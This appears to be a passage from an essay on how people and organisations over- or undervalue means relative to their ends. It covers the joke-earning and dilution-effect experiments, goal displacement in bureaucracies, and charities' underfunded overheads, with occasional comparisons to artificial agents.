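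A second experiment largely rules out the possibility that people earned spare chocolates, at only 20 presses each, in case they were hungrier than expected, because in this experiment surplus rewards did harm. Participants earned jokes, and the computer then fitted all of them into three minutes. The best number was 6.6 on average, or about 27 seconds per joke, but participants earned 11.3, or about 16 seconds per joke. Participants who were first asked how many jokes they wanted earned only 6.9 and were happier at the end.

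A question that made participants think about how many jokes they would enjoy removed nearly all of the excess. If they had wanted a large number of jokes for its own sake, the question should have made less difference. The agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* were less responsive, and most kept searching after calling the results useless. But those agents judged each result as it came, whereas the participants chose a number before they started. Asking an agent to say in advance how much information it needs would be a closer comparison.

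Greed may explain some overearning. *When enough is not enough* found that greedier people overearned more in an experiment with 153 participants. A follow-up survey suggested that greedier people care more about pursuing wealth, but not that they mind the work less. In a further experiment, people still overearned the second time they took part, though less than the first time. Hsee presents the original results only as a sign of what may happen outside the laboratory, where people also have good reasons to save.

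### When more uses make a means look worse

People can also undervalue a means because it serves several ends. Zhang, Fishbach and Kruglanski (2007) call this the *dilution effect*. On their account, people associate a means with each goal it serves, and every additional goal weakens the other associations. People who hear that exercise protects both the heart and the bones will then think it helps the heart less than people who hear only about the heart do. In one of their experiments, people who had used a pen's laser pointer were less likely to choose that pen when they only needed to write.

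Chernev (2007), in *Jack of All Trades or Master of One*, similarly found that people thought a consumer product that specialised in one feature was better on that feature than an all-in-one product, even when the feature was identical in both.

The dilution effect is consistent with the weighted sum, because it concerns how useful a means seems for each goal, and the sum adds those values up. Suppose a means seems to raise the chance of success by 0.3 when it serves one goal, but by only 0.2 for each goal when it serves three. If the goals are equally important, its total value still doubles. The total rises unless the perceived benefit per goal falls to a third or less of its original level. Dilution matters most when only one of the goals is active. In *The multifinality constraints effect*, Köpetz, Faber and colleagues (2011) report five experiments in which people with several active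 goals narrowed their choice to means that advanced all of them.

Money poses a different problem because money spent on one objective can't be spent on another. A gift card that works in two shops is worth only as much as the best thing its owner can buy with it. Spiller and Ariely (2020), in *How does the perceived value of a medium of exchange depend on...*, suspected that people instead average the values of its possible uses. If the best use is worth $10 and the other $6, someone who averages will value the card at $8.

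In two experiments with 2,205 people in total, adding a much less attractive use lowered what people would pay. This undervaluation disappeared when people first stated their preferences between the uses. As with the jokes, people weighed the means more sensibly once they had thought about the end. An agent that calculates the value of a means from its objectives has no reason to make the averaging error or the dilution error. Dilution in particular depends on how human memory associates means with goals.

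### Rules that outlast their reasons

The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar change in organisations in his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*. An office needs its staff to act predictably, so it trains them to follow rules strictly. In time, they treat the rules as absolute and lose sight of the purposes behind them. This is *goal displacement*, in which an instrumental value becomes a terminal one. In cases the rule-makers didn't foresee, the strictness that usually makes the office efficient defeats the office's purpose.

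Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew over the South Pole with the American explorer Richard Byrd. The US Department of Labor ruled that Balchen couldn't become a citizen because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence. Merton offers cases and an explanation but no measurements. Part of his explanation still applies to artificial agents. He points out that officials' pay, promotion and pensions reward them for conforming, and a proxy reward that gives an agent points for a useful step has the same effect, whatever the agent's psychology.

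An American charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, went through something close to a removal test. It had built a national network of volunteers to raise money against polio. In 1955 a large trial showed that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked, and in 1958 the foundation took up birth defects instead of closing. The network outlived its first objective because the foundation found another it could serve. An agent might do the same if it can choose its own tasks, but not if its users set them all.

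Some administrations grow while their work shrinks. In 1955 the historian C. Northcote Parkinson pointed out that the British Admiralty grew from 2,000 officials in 1914 to 3,569 in 1928, while the number of large warships in service fell from 62 to 20. He argued that officials want subordinates and make work for one another. The figures don't establish the cause, since ships and their administration also became more complicated.

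Spending can also look pointless when it is a sensible response to budget rules. Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that US federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the budget year as in an average week, and that their year-end computing projects had lower quality ratings. But it makes sense for an agency to keep a reserve for unexpected needs, and most of its money expires if it isn't spent by the end of the year. If the reserve is still there in the last week, even a mediocre project is worth more to the agency than money it is about to lose.

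### Charities that spend too little on overheads

Charities, by contrast, often neglect accounting, staff training and computers, which help with every programme they run, because donors prefer to pay for the programmes themselves. In *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (2009), Ann Goggins Gregory and Don Howard argue that funders expect unrealistically low overheads, so charities spend too little on them and report even less than they spend, which confirms the funders' expectations. Gregory and Howard cite earlier research that found charities with broken computers and staff who lacked the training for their jobs. At four youth charities they examined, actual overheads were 17–35% of costs, but the charities reported 13–22%.

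Each funder acts like a task that must justify the full cost of a shared means by itself, and turns down spending that would be worthwhile for all the programmes together. In a 2016 study of 20 non-profits, the consultancy Bridgespan found that indirect costs ranged from 21% to 89% of direct costs, with a median of 40%. If a charity at the median spends $1 million directly on its programmes and its funders add 15% for overheads, it has $150,000 for shared functions that cost $400,000.

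This problem applies to artificial agents more directly than most findings about people do, because it comes from how budgets are divided. A company that gives each task to a separate agent could avoid it by funding shared work, such as an index of its records, from a central budget, much as some funders give a charity money that isn't tied to any programme.
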